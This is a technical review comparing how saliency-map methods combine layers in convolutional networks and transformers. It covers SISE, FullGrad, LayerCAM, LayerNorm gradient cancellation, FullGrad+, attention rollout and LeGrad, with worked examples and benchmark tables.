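*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, by Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, presents SISE, a method that uses deep maps to filter shallow ones. SISE makes one map at the end of each block of layers by masking the picture with that layer's channels and recording the network's confidence, much as Score-CAM does at the last layer. Starting with the earliest map, it adds the next block's map, then deletes everything outside the region that the later map marks as active. It repeats this up to the last block, so shallow detail remains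 only where the deeper maps are also active.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues compared SISE with established methods on PASCAL VOC. The table shows three of their measures, in per cent. "Inside" is the share of a map's total score that falls on the object, "overlap" is the IoU of the top 20% of pixels with the object, and "drop" (lower is better) is the loss of confidence when the network is given only the top 15% of pixels.

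| Method | VGG16: inside | overlap | drop | ResNet-50: inside | overlap | drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 55.4 | 26.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 | 32.2 | 35.8 |
| Score-CAM | 46.4 | 27.7 | 39.8 | 35.6 | 31.0 | 35.4 |
| FullGrad | 38.7 | 26.6 | 60.8 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 66.0 |
| SISE | 60.5 | 27.8 | 38.4 | 66.1 | 31.4 | 30.9 |

Of the methods in the table, Score-CAM is the closest to SISE with only the last layer. SISE's overlap is higher than Score-CAM's by 0.1 points on VGG16 and 0.4 on ResNet-50, and its drop is lower by 1.4 and 4.4 points. The large improvement is in the share of the score inside the object, which could come from deleting the weak background rather than from adding early detail. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM located the object slightly better than SISE, as measured by overlap, but was clearly less faithful, as measured by drop.

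SISE also differs from Score-CAM by discarding channels whose average gradient is zero or negative and by giving less weight to masks that reveal a large part of the picture. Sattarzadeh and colleagues write that the last block matters most and that the intermediate ones improve the result, but they don't measure how leaving out a block changes the scores. Their ablation varies how many channels the method keeps. Keeping only channels with an average gradient above half of their layer's maximum cut the running time on ResNet-50 from 9.2 to 0.65 seconds and made the maps only slightly worse. Most channels therefore contribute little, which is a reason to be wary of schemes that scale every channel to the same peak.

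*Region-CAM* removes noise differently. At each layer it adds up the positive gradients over all channels, then sums the layers without depth weights. On VGG16 the shallow maps came out scattered. The paper tentatively attributes this to max pooling, which is consistent with the sparse gradients that max pooling produces. To fill the gaps, the method groups neighbouring points with similar shallow features into regions and replaces each score with its region's average.

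On the PASCAL VOC training pictures, the resulting maps overlapped the true object outlines by 60.1%, compared with 46.5% for the original class activation map, which uses only the last layer. On the COCO validation pictures, the overlap rose from 20.2% to 36.4%. The method also scored 51.7% on an ImageNet location test, 4.5 points higher than LayerCAM.

These are large gains in locating objects, but they come from the whole procedure. The regions follow visible boundaries and are the same whichever class the user asks about. Averaging within them tends to make a map fit an object's outline even if the network relied on only part of the object. If a classifier recognises a cat by its ears, a faithful map would mark the ears, while a map averaged over a region containing the whole cat would mark the body as well. The averaged map would be better for producing training outlines, which is the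 purpose of *Region-CAM*, but it would be a less accurate explanation of what the classifier used.

### FullGrad under different tests

FullGrad adds bias-gradients from every layer, so its results could be read as evidence that early layers help. Srinivas and Fleuret tested it on ImageNet by blacking out the *least* salient pixels and measuring how much VGG16's output changed. They chose the least salient pixels because removing the most salient ones had changed the output about as much as random removal did for several saliency methods. Scattered black pixels create sharp edges that disrupt the network's output wherever they are.

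Removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked least important changed the network's output less than removing those picked by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or two other gradient methods, so FullGrad was the best of the five at finding pixels that did not matter. It also did best on the remove-and-retrain test, which used a nine-layer network and the small photographs of CIFAR-100. Both results are for the version of FullGrad that takes absolute values and rescales every channel.

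Signed maps did better at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3. Srinivas and Fleuret measured this by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two digits' probabilities. The signed version of FullGrad changed the log-odds by 12.9 on average, compared with 8.3 for the version with absolute values and 11.9 for the plain gradient. The results varied a lot between pictures, with standard deviations of about 18 to 21, so the signed version's lead over the plain gradient is unimpressive. When they removed the least salient half of the pixels from handwritten digits, the version with absolute values did better because it changed the output less, by 6% rather than 19%.

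Neither version in the digit experiments rescaled the maps, so the comparison shows the effect of keeping the signs, not of normalisation. The ImageNet results don't isolate normalisation either, because the alternative that did worse lacked both the rescaling and the absolute values. Srinivas and Fleuret also didn't remove individual layers or change the depth weights, so FullGrad's lead over Grad-CAM could come from its early layers, its use of biases or its treatment of individual channels.

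FullGrad's lead over Grad-CAM also disappears in the comparison by Sattarzadeh and colleagues, where the drop on ResNet-50 was 66% for FullGrad and 36% for Grad-CAM. Both tests remove low-scoring pixels, but theirs keeps only 15% of the picture. A sharply detailed map may then leave thin fragments that the network cannot recognise, while a blob leaves one connected piece. The choice of pictures also matters, because PASCAL VOC photographs often show several classes and FullGrad takes absolute values, which gives a high score to evidence against the chosen class.

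### The best layer depends on the test

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, provide the clearest evidence that no single ordering of layers suits every test. The paper is mainly about splitting a ReLU network into two simpler ones, but they also searched for the best layer for several established saliency methods. They used 50 ImageNet pictures to pick one layer for location and one for faithfulness, then tested both on another 566.

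Their faithfulness test, pixel flipping, replaces the most salient pixels with the picture's average colour, 112 at a time, and records how far the class score falls. A larger total fall is better. The table gives their results for LayerCAM and two baselines: a map of random noise and the object's true outline used as a saliency map. The pixel-flipping scores cover the first 20% of pixels and can be compared only within one network.

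| Network and map | Share of score on the object | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, second stage | 0.55 | 86.5% | 1.43 |
| ResNet18, last stage | 0.66 | 97.1% | 0.89 |
| ResNet18, random noise | 0.43 | 44.0% | 1.07 |
| ResNet18, true outline | 1.00 | 100% | 0.74 |
| VGG16, second convolutional layer | 0.58 | 85.5% | 2.19 |
| VGG16, middle layer | 0.58 | 79.8% | 2.47 |
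| VGG16, random noise | 0.43 | 45.8% | 1.59 |
| VGG16, true outline | 1.00 | 100% | 1.05 |

In ResNet18, maps from the last stage located the object better than maps from the second stage but did worse at pixel flipping. In VGG16, LayerCAM had its best location scores at a very early layer and its best pixel-flipping scores at a middle layer. Almost all the methods that Zimmermann and Loho tried on VGG16 did best at pixel flipping at that same middle layer. Maps from later layers were also more stable. When Zimmermann and Loho changed the picture slightly, LayerCAM's map from the second convolutional layer changed about twice as much as its map from the middle layer.

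Their formula for LayerCAM sets negative scores to zero only after adding up the channels, so it is gradient times activation with the negative totals removed. Jiang and colleagues' published version removes negative gradients before adding up the channels, and its best layers could be different.

The pixel-flipping scores probably don't prove that middle layers are more faithful and deserve more weight. Random noise beat both the true outline and the last-stage LayerCAM map in ResNet18, though noise contains no information about what the network used. This is probably because holes scattered over the whole picture do more damage than a hole in one place, as Srinivas and Fleuret found. Early maps are more scattered than late ones, so the same effect may explain part of their advantage. It can't explain all of it, since the second-stage and middle-layer maps also beat the noise by a wide margin.

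Zimmermann and Loho suggest combining layers as a next step, but they report scores only for single layers. A test of a combination could include, as a control, an early-layer map with its scores shuffled to random positions. If adding the shuffled map raised the pixel-flipping score as much as adding the real one, the gain would have come from scattering the flipped pixels rather than from anything the early layer had detected.

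## How scale changes with depth in transformers

A standard vision transformer keeps the same token grid size at every layer, so grid size does not make early maps fainter than late ones. At any depth, a total score of 10 spread over 14 by 14 patches averages about 0.05 per patch, and enlarging the map copies each patch's score to 256 pixels.

Differences in scale between layers are also less arbitrary in transformers than in plain ReLU networks. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so one can rescale the whole stream but not the stream at a single depth. The remaining differences come mainly from the stream growing with depth and from LayerNorm, which removes the stream's length before each layer uses it.

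### One direct share per layer

Most current transformers are *pre-norm*: each layer normalises a copy of the stream, computes an output from it and adds that output to the stream. The final stream is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers. A last LayerNorm rescales this sum, and the model multiplies the result by a set of weights to get the class score. (A real layer adds two outputs, one from its attention step and one from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The examples here treat them as one.)

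For a vector h with d entries, the RMSNorm version of LayerNorm divides by the scale

s = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

If we hold s at the value the model computed, the score f splits exactly into shares:

f = w·h₀/s + w·u₁/s + … + w·u_L/s

Here h₀ is the initial vector, uₗ is the output of layer l and w is the vector of weights for the class. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A bias in the last step would add one more term. Ordinary LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, but that step is linear and splits in the same way.

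Suppose a model has three layers, two entries per vector and weights of (5, −5):

| Source | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vector | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Layer 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | +1 |
| Layer 2 | (1, −1) | (4, 2) | +2 |
| Layer 3 | (3, −1) | (7, 1) | +4 |

The scale of the final stream is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the score is (5·7 − 5·1)/5 = 6, which is also the sum of the shares. All the shares are in units of the class score, so adding them requires no normalisation. The size of a layer's output doesn't reliably indicate its share. Layer 1 adds a longer vector than layer 2 but has half the share, because its vector is mostly orthogonal to the weights.

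The split omits a layer's indirect effect through later layers. Suppose layer 3 contributed its 4 only because layer 1 had detected a cat's ear. The split would credit all 4 to layer 3 and only 1 to layer 1. It also ignores each layer's effect on the scale. Without layer 3, the stream would end at (4, 2), and the scale and the score would both be about 3.2. Removing layer 3 therefore lowers the score by 2.8, whereas the split credits it with 4.

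In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned direct shares into saliency maps for models that answer questions about pictures. An attention step's output is a weighted sum of vectors from different tokens, so they split it further into one part per image token. They multiplied each part by the output weights for the generated word, added the results over all layers and dropped the negative totals. The method needs no depth weights, but it leaves out the MLPs' shares, which are hard to assign to particular tokens.

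Gong and colleagues tested the maps on captions for COCO photographs, scaling each caption's log-likelihood so that the original picture scores 100 and a blank one 0. Deleting the top 5% of pixels lowered the score to 71, compared with 76 for the best of six other methods. Inserting 30% of the pixels into a blank picture raised it to 45.2, slightly below the best competitor's 45.7. They justify leaving out indirect effects by citing earlier work that found them minor. Experiments on language models, described below, suggest that leaving them out is safer for late layers than for early ones.

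### Why gradient times activation cancels out

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the score, and it follows that gradient times activation adds up to the score. The same reasoning gives a different result just before a transformer's final LayerNorm. Doubling the stream there also doubles the scale s, so the normalised vector and the score stay the same. For any positive factor k,

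f(kh) = f(h)

Lengthening h by a tiny fraction therefore changes the score by nothing. That change is also the fraction times the sum of gradient times activation, so

Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ = 0

In the three-layer example, the gradient at (7, 1) is (0.16, −1.12), and 7 · 0.16 − 1 · 1.12 = 0. The final LayerNorm rescales each token separately, so this sum is zero for every token and a gradient-times-activation map taken at this point is blank.

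After the LayerNorm, the vector is (1.4, 0.2), the gradient is (5, −5) and the total is 6. Two programs described as mapping the last layer could therefore produce an empty map and a full one, depending on whether they use the vector before or after the LayerNorm.

Earlier layers are affected too. Let hₗ be the stream after layer l, gₗ the gradient there and Tₗ = gₗ·hₗ the layer total. The next layer takes its input through a LayerNorm, so lengthening hₗ slightly leaves that layer's output uₗ₊₁ unchanged. It only lengthens one part of the sum hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ₊₁. This gives

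Tₗ = gₗ₊₁·hₗ = Tₗ₊₁ − gₗ₊₁·uₗ₊₁

Starting from T_L = 0 and working backwards,

Tₗ = −(gₗ₊₁·uₗ₊₁ + … + g_L·u_L)

The layer total is the negative of the sum of the later layers' gradient-times-output terms. In the example, we assume that small changes in the stream don't alter the three layers' outputs, so the gradient is (0.16, −1.12) throughout. The last column shows the totals when the scale s is treated as a constant, a fix explained below.

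| Point in the stream | Value | Layer total | Layer total with s constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | −2.08 | −1 |
| After layer 1 | (3, 3) | −2.88 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | (4, 2) | −1.60 | 2 |
| After layer 3 | (7, 1) | 0 | 6 |

The class score is 6, but none of the ordinary totals is positive. For example, the total after layer 2 is −(3 · 0.16 + 1 · 1.12) = −1.60, which is the negative of layer 3's term.

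The formula also holds for each token separately. If the later layers' outputs at a patch support the class on balance, that patch gets a negative score. Dropping the negative scores, as many saliency methods do, would remove the patches where the model added the most evidence for the class.

In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the fraction of the total that remains after a LayerNorm is the constant divided by the sum of the constant and the variance of the entries. With a constant of 0.000001 and a variance of 1, about a millionth remains.

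In *post-norm* models, such as BERT, LayerNorm comes after each addition and rescales the residual stream itself. A gradient-times-activation map taken just before any of these LayerNorms is blank, so the problem arises at every layer.

### Treating the scale as a constant

Ali and colleagues prevent the cancellation by treating the LayerNorm scale as a constant when they compute gradients, which doesn't change the model's output. In the example, the gradient becomes (5, −5)/5 = (1, −1), and the total after layer 3 becomes 6, which equals the class score.

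The repaired totals of −1, 0, 2 and 6 are cumulative sums of the direct shares because the example assumed that the layers' outputs don't respond to small changes in the stream, so those outputs act like biases. In a repaired model without biases, where every layer's output is linear in the stream, each layer's total would be 6. After the repair, adding the layer maps therefore counts the same score repeatedly, as it does in ReLU networks.

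Attention needs a similar repair, because it multiplies the tokens' vectors by proportions that also depend on the tokens. Ali and colleagues hold these proportions constant too. They tested both repairs by adding words to an empty text in order of relevance and tracking the probability of the correct class. On a set of film-review sentences, the area under the probability curve was 0.847 for ordinary gradient times input, 0.855 with the attention repair, 0.907 with the LayerNorm repair and 0.908 with both. The LayerNorm repair alone also beat the attention repair alone on the other eight datasets.

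They also compared the sum of the scores with the model's output. For a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the ordinary sums were almost anticorrelated with the output, which surprised them. The minus sign in the formula for Tₗ may partly explain this, since that model is pre-norm.

The repair divides up the score that the model computed, treating the scale as fixed. The repaired scores therefore no longer predict the effect of a small change, whereas the ordinary gradient correctly implies that lengthening the final stream leaves the class score unchanged. So the repair suits a map of contributions but not a map of sensitivity.

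### LibraGrad and FullGrad+

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) applied these repairs to vision transformers and added two more. Many activation functions multiply their input by a gate that depends on that input, and LibraGrad holds the gate constant. In MLPs that multiply two branches together, gradient times activation counts the product twice, so LibraGrad halves the gradient of each branch.

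Completeness was measured as the gap between the model's output and the sum of the scores. For FullGrad, the average gap over seven models fell from 11.0 to 0.0.

Their best map overall was FullGrad+, which adds the gradient-times-activation maps of all layers to the bias-gradients that FullGrad already uses. The table compares its scores, averaged over the seven models, with those of two single-layer maps. HiResCAM is gradient times activation at one layer. The segmentation score measures how well the map separates the object's pixels from the background, and the deletion score measures the damage from removing the most salient regions. Higher is better for both.

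| Map | Segmentation, ordinary | Segmentation, repaired | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation at the input | 39.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| HiResCAM | 48.5 | 65.1 | 34.2 | 50.6 |
| FullGrad+ | 43.4 | 67.9 | 40.6 | 64.2 |

Random maps scored 38.3 on segmentation and 25.4 on deletion. Adding up the layers located objects less well than HiResCAM with ordinary gradients but better on average with repaired ones, though HiResCAM still had the higher segmentation score on three of the seven models. FullGrad+ had the better deletion score on all seven. Whether combining layers helps can therefore depend on repairing the gradients, at least for locating objects.

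Mehri and colleagues also switched off parts of the method on a small model, EVA2-S. The full method had a deletion score of 71.7. Without the LayerNorm repair, the score fell to 49.9, almost as low as the ordinary version's 48.0. It fell to 65.2 without the attention repair and to 61.2 without either repair. Repairing attention alone gave a lower score than repairing neither, so the errors must partly offset each other. Leaving out the bias-gradients made almost no difference, with a score of 71.5, so nearly all of the result on this model came from the layer maps.

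FullGrad+ is not complete, even with the repairs, because adding the layer maps counts the class score repeatedly. The completeness test found a zero gap for FullGrad, which counts each share of the score once. FullGrad+ still did better than the complete map at the input. Mehri and colleagues did not vary the depth weights or search for each model's best single layer, so these results do not show that equal weights are best.

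### How the residual stream grows

In a pre-norm model, the residual stream gets longer because every layer adds to it and none rescales it. The 2025 paper *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* estimates the rate by treating the layers' outputs as independent random vectors of length 1. The squared length of their sum is then, on average, the number of layers. After 100 layers the stream has a length of about 10, so the next layer's output is about a tenth as long as the stream.

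In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for pre-norm models before training. The average squared length after l layers lies between (1 + l/2) · d and (1 + 3l/2) · d, where d is the number of entries. In post-norm models it stays constant, because LayerNorm resets it after every addition. They also show that the derivative of LayerNorm is inversely proportional to the length of its input. If the stream is twice as long, the same small change to it has half the effect on the next layer's input.

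Training makes the growth faster. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked language models with 1.5 billion parameters during training. The variance of the pre-norm stream grew roughly linearly with depth at first and exponentially later, while the variance of the post-norm stream stayed about constant. In a third design, Peri-LN, which also normalises each layer's output before adding it to the stream, the variance grew moderately. The open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use versions of this design, so current transformers differ in how activation size changes with depth.

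Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this growth makes late layers ineffective. A pre-norm layer adds a correction to its input, and the correction responds less to changes in the input as the stream grows. If the variance grows exponentially, the layer's derivative approaches that of a layer that returns its input unchanged. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed activations and weights, but measured derivatives in LLaMA2-7B follow the same pattern.

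Exponential growth of the stream does not imply that late layers' outputs are small compared with it. If the stream gets 10% longer at each layer, each layer must add a vector at least 10% as long as the stream. Researchers therefore have to measure the ratio of output length to stream length directly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured it in Llama 3.1 70B, a pre-norm language model. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

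### What late layers contribute

Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several language models without retraining them. In the pre-norm models, removing a layer after about the 18th usually had little effect on a test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, which is post-norm, removing late layers hurt performance, while early layers could be removed with little effect. Two small models that differed only in the position of LayerNorm showed the same contrast, so its position probably causes the difference.

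One proposed remedy is to multiply the output of the LayerNorm in layer l by 1/√l, which slows the growth of the residual stream. This scaling lowered the training loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it and found no improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. Instead, the scaling seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Slower growth may therefore help training without making late layers more useful.

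Csordás and colleagues measured a layer's effect on later layers separately from its effect on the prediction by skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the layers after it computed, but changed the prediction for the current word about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Late layers therefore affect the prediction mostly through their direct shares, while early layers also have large indirect effects. A map of direct shares, like the one in *Saliency-R1*, is likely to undercount early layers as a result.

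Larger models do not seem to use a greater fraction of their layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the fraction stayed roughly constant across model sizes and task difficulties, and that training for long reasoning did not raise it.

The most systematic comparison is the benchmark *DEPTHBENCH*, for which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten transformer designs with about 400 million parameters each. For every pair of layers in the last three quarters of each model, they measured how much skipping the earlier layer changed the later one's output and how much swapping the two changed the model's loss. The table gives the share of pairs above a fixed threshold in 32-layer models.

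| Design | Skipping changes the later layer by more than 45% | Swapping changes the loss by more than 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | About 1% | About 8% |
| Hyper-connections | About 7% | About 35% |
| Full attention residuals | About 16% | About 46% |

Hyper-connections keep several residual streams and mix them. Full attention residuals give each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. In the pre-norm model, most late layers made small changes, and swapping them with each other did little harm. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the differences between designs are large.

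The newer designs also complicate the split into direct shares. In a pre-norm model, every output enters the final sum with a weight of 1. With attention residuals, the weights differ between layers and depend on the input, so the split has to include these weights. Wang and colleagues report that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already use related designs.

These experiments used language models. Vision transformers share the pre-norm structure, but it's uncertain how closely their late layers follow the same pattern.

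### Which layers look stronger

A map of the residual stream's activations tends to be brighter in the late layers of a pre-norm model, because the activations grow with depth. In a post-norm model, LayerNorm keeps the brightness about level across layers.

Gradient maps can show the opposite pattern. In a pre-norm model, the gradient passes back along the residual stream unchanged, and each layer adds to it. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) proves that, before training, gradients with respect to activations are therefore at least as large in early layers as in late ones. Maps of gradients alone should be brighter in early layers. In a post-norm model, LayerNorm sits on the main path, so backpropagation multiplies the gradient by LayerNorm's derivative at every layer. *B2T Connection* (2022) identifies this as the probable reason post-norm gradients vanish towards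 the input. Kim and colleagues observed the same shrinkage in trained post-norm models, where gradient maps would be brighter in late layers.

In a pre-norm model with ordinary gradients, the product of gradients and activations must fall to zero at the final residual stream, rather than averaging their two patterns. The last layer can therefore have no influence on a plain sum of layer maps. Normalising each layer would be a bad remedy, because dividing a nearly blank map by its maximum would turn rounding errors into a bright pattern.

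Repairing the gradients makes the layer totals nearly equal, apart from the biases, but those totals include the class token, which has no position in the image. If the model predicts the class from that token alone, the patch tokens can't affect the score after the last attention step. Their gradients there are zero, with or without the repair, so the visible part of the map is blank at the last layer. The class token accounts for the whole layer total, which still equals the class score. Models that average their patch tokens to make the prediction don't have this problem.

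## Whether every transformer layer should count equally

In a transformer, the strength of a layer's saliency map depends on how far the residual stream has grown and on how the saliency method handles LayerNorm, neither of which measures how much the layer mattered. Rescaling all the maps to the same strength gives every layer equal weight in the combined map. This removes arbitrary differences in scale, but it may also remove real differences in how much the layers mattered.

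### The argument for equal weights

The scale of a layer's saliency map depends partly on factors unrelated to the layer's importance. In a pre-norm transformer, activations grow with depth while gradients can shrink, so the same layer can look strong in a map based on activations and weak in one based on gradients.

Equal weighting also assumes that every layer takes part in the computation. In *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) report that task-relevant information is spread across a model's layers, and they train a small classifier to draw on all of them. However, such a classifier can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. The layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues are better evidence of whether layers take part, though they used a language model. Early layers affected what later ones computed,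 and late layers affected the prediction directly.

If both premises hold, no layer should dominate the map just because its values are large. This removes one reason for unequal weights but doesn't show that equal weights are right. Equal weighting is a default when nothing else is known about the layers, much as one might average several thermometers without knowing which is accurate, and evidence about individual layers would override it.

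Equal weights also have a practical advantage, because using all the layers leaves researchers with one less choice to make. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to these models. They count well over 100 plausible heatmaps for one picture on one standard model, depending on the layer, the point inside the layer and the way of weighting, and a researcher could pick the most convincing one. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, defend their multi-layer method on similar grounds, since the most active layer varied between classes and even between models of the same size.

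### Equal coefficients and equal influence

"Equal weight" can mean that every map has the same coefficient in the sum or the same influence on the result. Suppose a model has three layers whose maps score two regions of a picture, a cat's ear and the sofa behind it. Layers 1 and 2 each give the ear 0.1 and the sofa 0, while layer 3 gives the ear 0 and the sofa 1.

| Combination | Ear | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
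| Add the raw maps | 0.2 | 1 |
| Divide each map by its maximum, then add | 2 | 1 |
| Merge layers 1 and 2, then divide and add | 1 | 1 |

The coefficients are equal in every row, but the sofa scores highest in the first, the ear scores highest in the second and the two tie in the third. The tie also shows that equal influence depends on what counts as one layer. An attention step and the MLP after it could count as one layer or two. If several neighbouring layers have nearly the same map, weighting layers equally also counts that pattern several times.

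A standard pre-norm transformer also adds its layers' outputs to the residual stream with equal coefficients, but the layers' direct shares of the stream can be very unequal. Models with attention residuals learn weights for earlier layers, which might seem suitable as depth weights for a saliency map.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) added a fixed preference for recent layers to an ordinary model, and the resulting weights only reproduced that preference. But in a model trained with attention residuals from the start, experiments found three patterns with causal effects. A model's internal depth weights therefore need testing before anyone uses them as an explanation.

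The best evidence for equal weights comes from FullGrad+ with repaired gradients, where the layers have equal coefficients and roughly equal totals. Mehri and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring regions on a standard vision transformer and measured the damage, averaged over four datasets. Repairing the gradients raised FullGrad+ from 48.1 to 62.8, the best result of the methods they compared. This shows that equal coefficients can work well, although equal totals don't guarantee equal influence, because positive and negative scores cancel differently in each layer.

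### When layers really contribute different amounts

Scaling the maps to the same range erases real differences between layers. If one layer directly contributes 4 to the class score and another contributes 0.04, dividing each map by its maximum makes the two layers look equally important.

A defender of equal weights can reply that the raw scale often doesn't measure contributions either, so it is better to remove the scale first and then add weights that have a stated reason. This works for maps whose scale is arbitrary, but not for direct shares, which are already in units of the class score and lose information when normalised.

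Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, separate scale from weight in this way. They explain object detectors in which each detected object has its own vector, called a query, that six layers refine in turn. The cross-attention of a query, meaning its attention to the positions in the picture, gives one map per layer. The method then has three steps:

1. It turns each layer's map into a non-negative distribution, so that only the pattern matters.
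2. It scores each layer by the class probability that the query has reached there, multiplied by the overlap between its predicted box and the target box.
3. It divides these scores by their sum and uses them as depth weights.

For example, a layer with a probability of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 scores 0.2, while a layer where both are 0.9 scores 0.81. If these were the only two layers, their weights would be about 20% and 80%. The final map combines a weighted average with a weighted product, which favours regions that are bright in every layer.

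These weights measure how good the prediction is at each layer, not how much that layer contributed to the final prediction. An early layer could be essential to the final prediction even if the query doesn't have a usable box yet. The experiments used the hand-drawn box as the target, so the weights depended on the same box that the location tests used for scoring.

### When a faint map is mostly noise

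If the maps from early layers are mostly noise, weighting them equally with later maps makes the combined map worse, even if the early layers are essential to the model.

An alternative to reducing a layer's weight is to clean its map. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) computes each layer's average attention map over a whole dataset, subtracts it from the map for each picture and drops the negative values. If a corner patch usually receives 5% of the attention and receives 6% in one picture, its score for that picture is 1%. Bousselham and colleagues use a similar correction for SigLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. They make a map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set the final map to zero wherever the prompt's map exceeds 0.8.

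Both corrections remove patterns that are always present, but not noise that changes from picture to picture. They can also remove real signal. If the objects in a dataset are usually central, the average map is bright in the centre, and subtracting it makes central objects fainter. Cleaning therefore answers only part of the objection, and each method still needs evidence that its cleaned early maps contain something useful.

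### When late tokens no longer stand for one patch

Attention moves information between tokens at every layer. In an image of a cat and a sofa, the token at the cat's ear may, by a late layer, also hold information about the rest of the cat and the sofa, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean the ear mattered. Wall and colleagues warn that deep representations often lose the local structure that convolutional networks preserve.

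This is an objection to late layers, and noise is usually the objection to early ones, so together they favour the middle of the network. In an example picture of a terrier, Wall and colleagues found that intermediate layers often marked the dog more plausibly than the final layer did, though they don't present this as a benchmark.

The best reply is that we can trace the mixing back to the original patches. We can do this by following attention through all the layers, without assuming that a late token still represents only its own patch. Attention rollout is the simplest method that does this.

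### Attention rollout multiplies the layers

Rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), treats each layer as an equal mixture of two paths. Half of a token's new content comes from other tokens through attention, and half comes from the token itself through the residual stream. If Wₗ is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its heads (the parallel attention operations in a layer), and I is the matrix that leaves every token unchanged, then

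Aₗ = 0.5 · Wₗ + 0.5 · I

Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the rollout. The row for the class token shows how much each patch contributes to it. With two layers, the product is

A₂A₁ = ¼ · (I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁)

Both layers have the same coefficient, but the last term tracks attention through both. A sum of separate layer maps has no such term. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses rollout instead of averaging because averaging treats each layer independently.

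*From Transformer to Biology* (2024) used a two-layer model of decisions in the game Pac-Man and found that leaving out the extra term barely changed the result, so rollout was almost a plain sum of the two layers' attention. With 12 layers, however, the product has 4,096 terms with equal coefficients, and only 12 of them involve just one layer's attention. On average, a term is the product of six attention matrices. Repeated averaging tends to even out the differences between patches, which could explain why deep rollout maps often look blurred.

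Rollout's fixed coefficient of one half is also a strong assumption. A layer whose output is a tenth as long as the residual stream gets the same coefficient as a layer whose output is as long as the stream. Rollout therefore ignores measured differences between layers, including those that don't come from arbitrary scaling.

Bousselham and colleagues compared rollout with the attention of the last layer alone. They removed the least relevant parts of each image first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better.

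| Model | Rollout | Last layer's attention |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 53.1 | 45.6 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on pictures with text | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| ViT-L/14 trained on pictures with text | 40.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-H/14 trained on pictures with text | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 trained on pictures with text | 38.4 | 56.6 |

Rollout won only on the ImageNet model and lost by the widest margin on the largest one. It also doesn't use the chosen class, so its maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates what reaches the class token regardless of which class scores highest.

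Some versions add class information by multiplying attention by its gradient. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) does this, adds the identity matrix, rescales each row to sum to 1 and multiplies together the matrices from only the last few layers. *CanopyFormer* (2026), which maps forest cover in images, uses the same steps for its last two blocks. The attention matrices in its earlier blocks aren't square, so they can't be multiplied together in this way.

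Rescaling the rows after adding I does not equalise the layers. If a row of gradient-weighted attention sums to 1, attention gets half of the weight, as in ordinary rollout. If the row sums to 0.01, attention gets about 1% and the layer has almost no effect on the combined map. The balance also depends on the unit of the output. *CanopyFormer* explains the total forest probability over all pixels. Explaining the average instead would divide every gradient by the number of pixels and push each layer towards I. Rescaling the attention before adding I would avoid this.

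### LeGrad averages gradients

LeGrad makes one map for each layer from gradients alone. It averages the tokens after layer l and applies the model's final classifier to the result, which gives that layer its own intermediate class score sₗ. If Aₗ(i,j) is the proportion of attention that token i pays to token j, the map is

Eₗ(j) = average over heads and over i of ReLU(∂sₗ/∂Aₗ(i,j))

The combined map is the plain average of these layer maps, with min-max scaling only at the end. Bousselham and colleagues say that using gradients alone lets them sum the layers "without further need for normalization". This is partly justified, because attention proportions sum to 1 in every layer, so each gradient measures the change in a class score per unit of attention.

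However, each layer's map explains a different class score. The map for layer 5 explains what the classifier would predict from layer 5, not the model's actual prediction. The classifier was trained on tokens from the last layer, so it may not suit those from an early layer. The early layer's map may then be faint even if later layers depend on its tokens.

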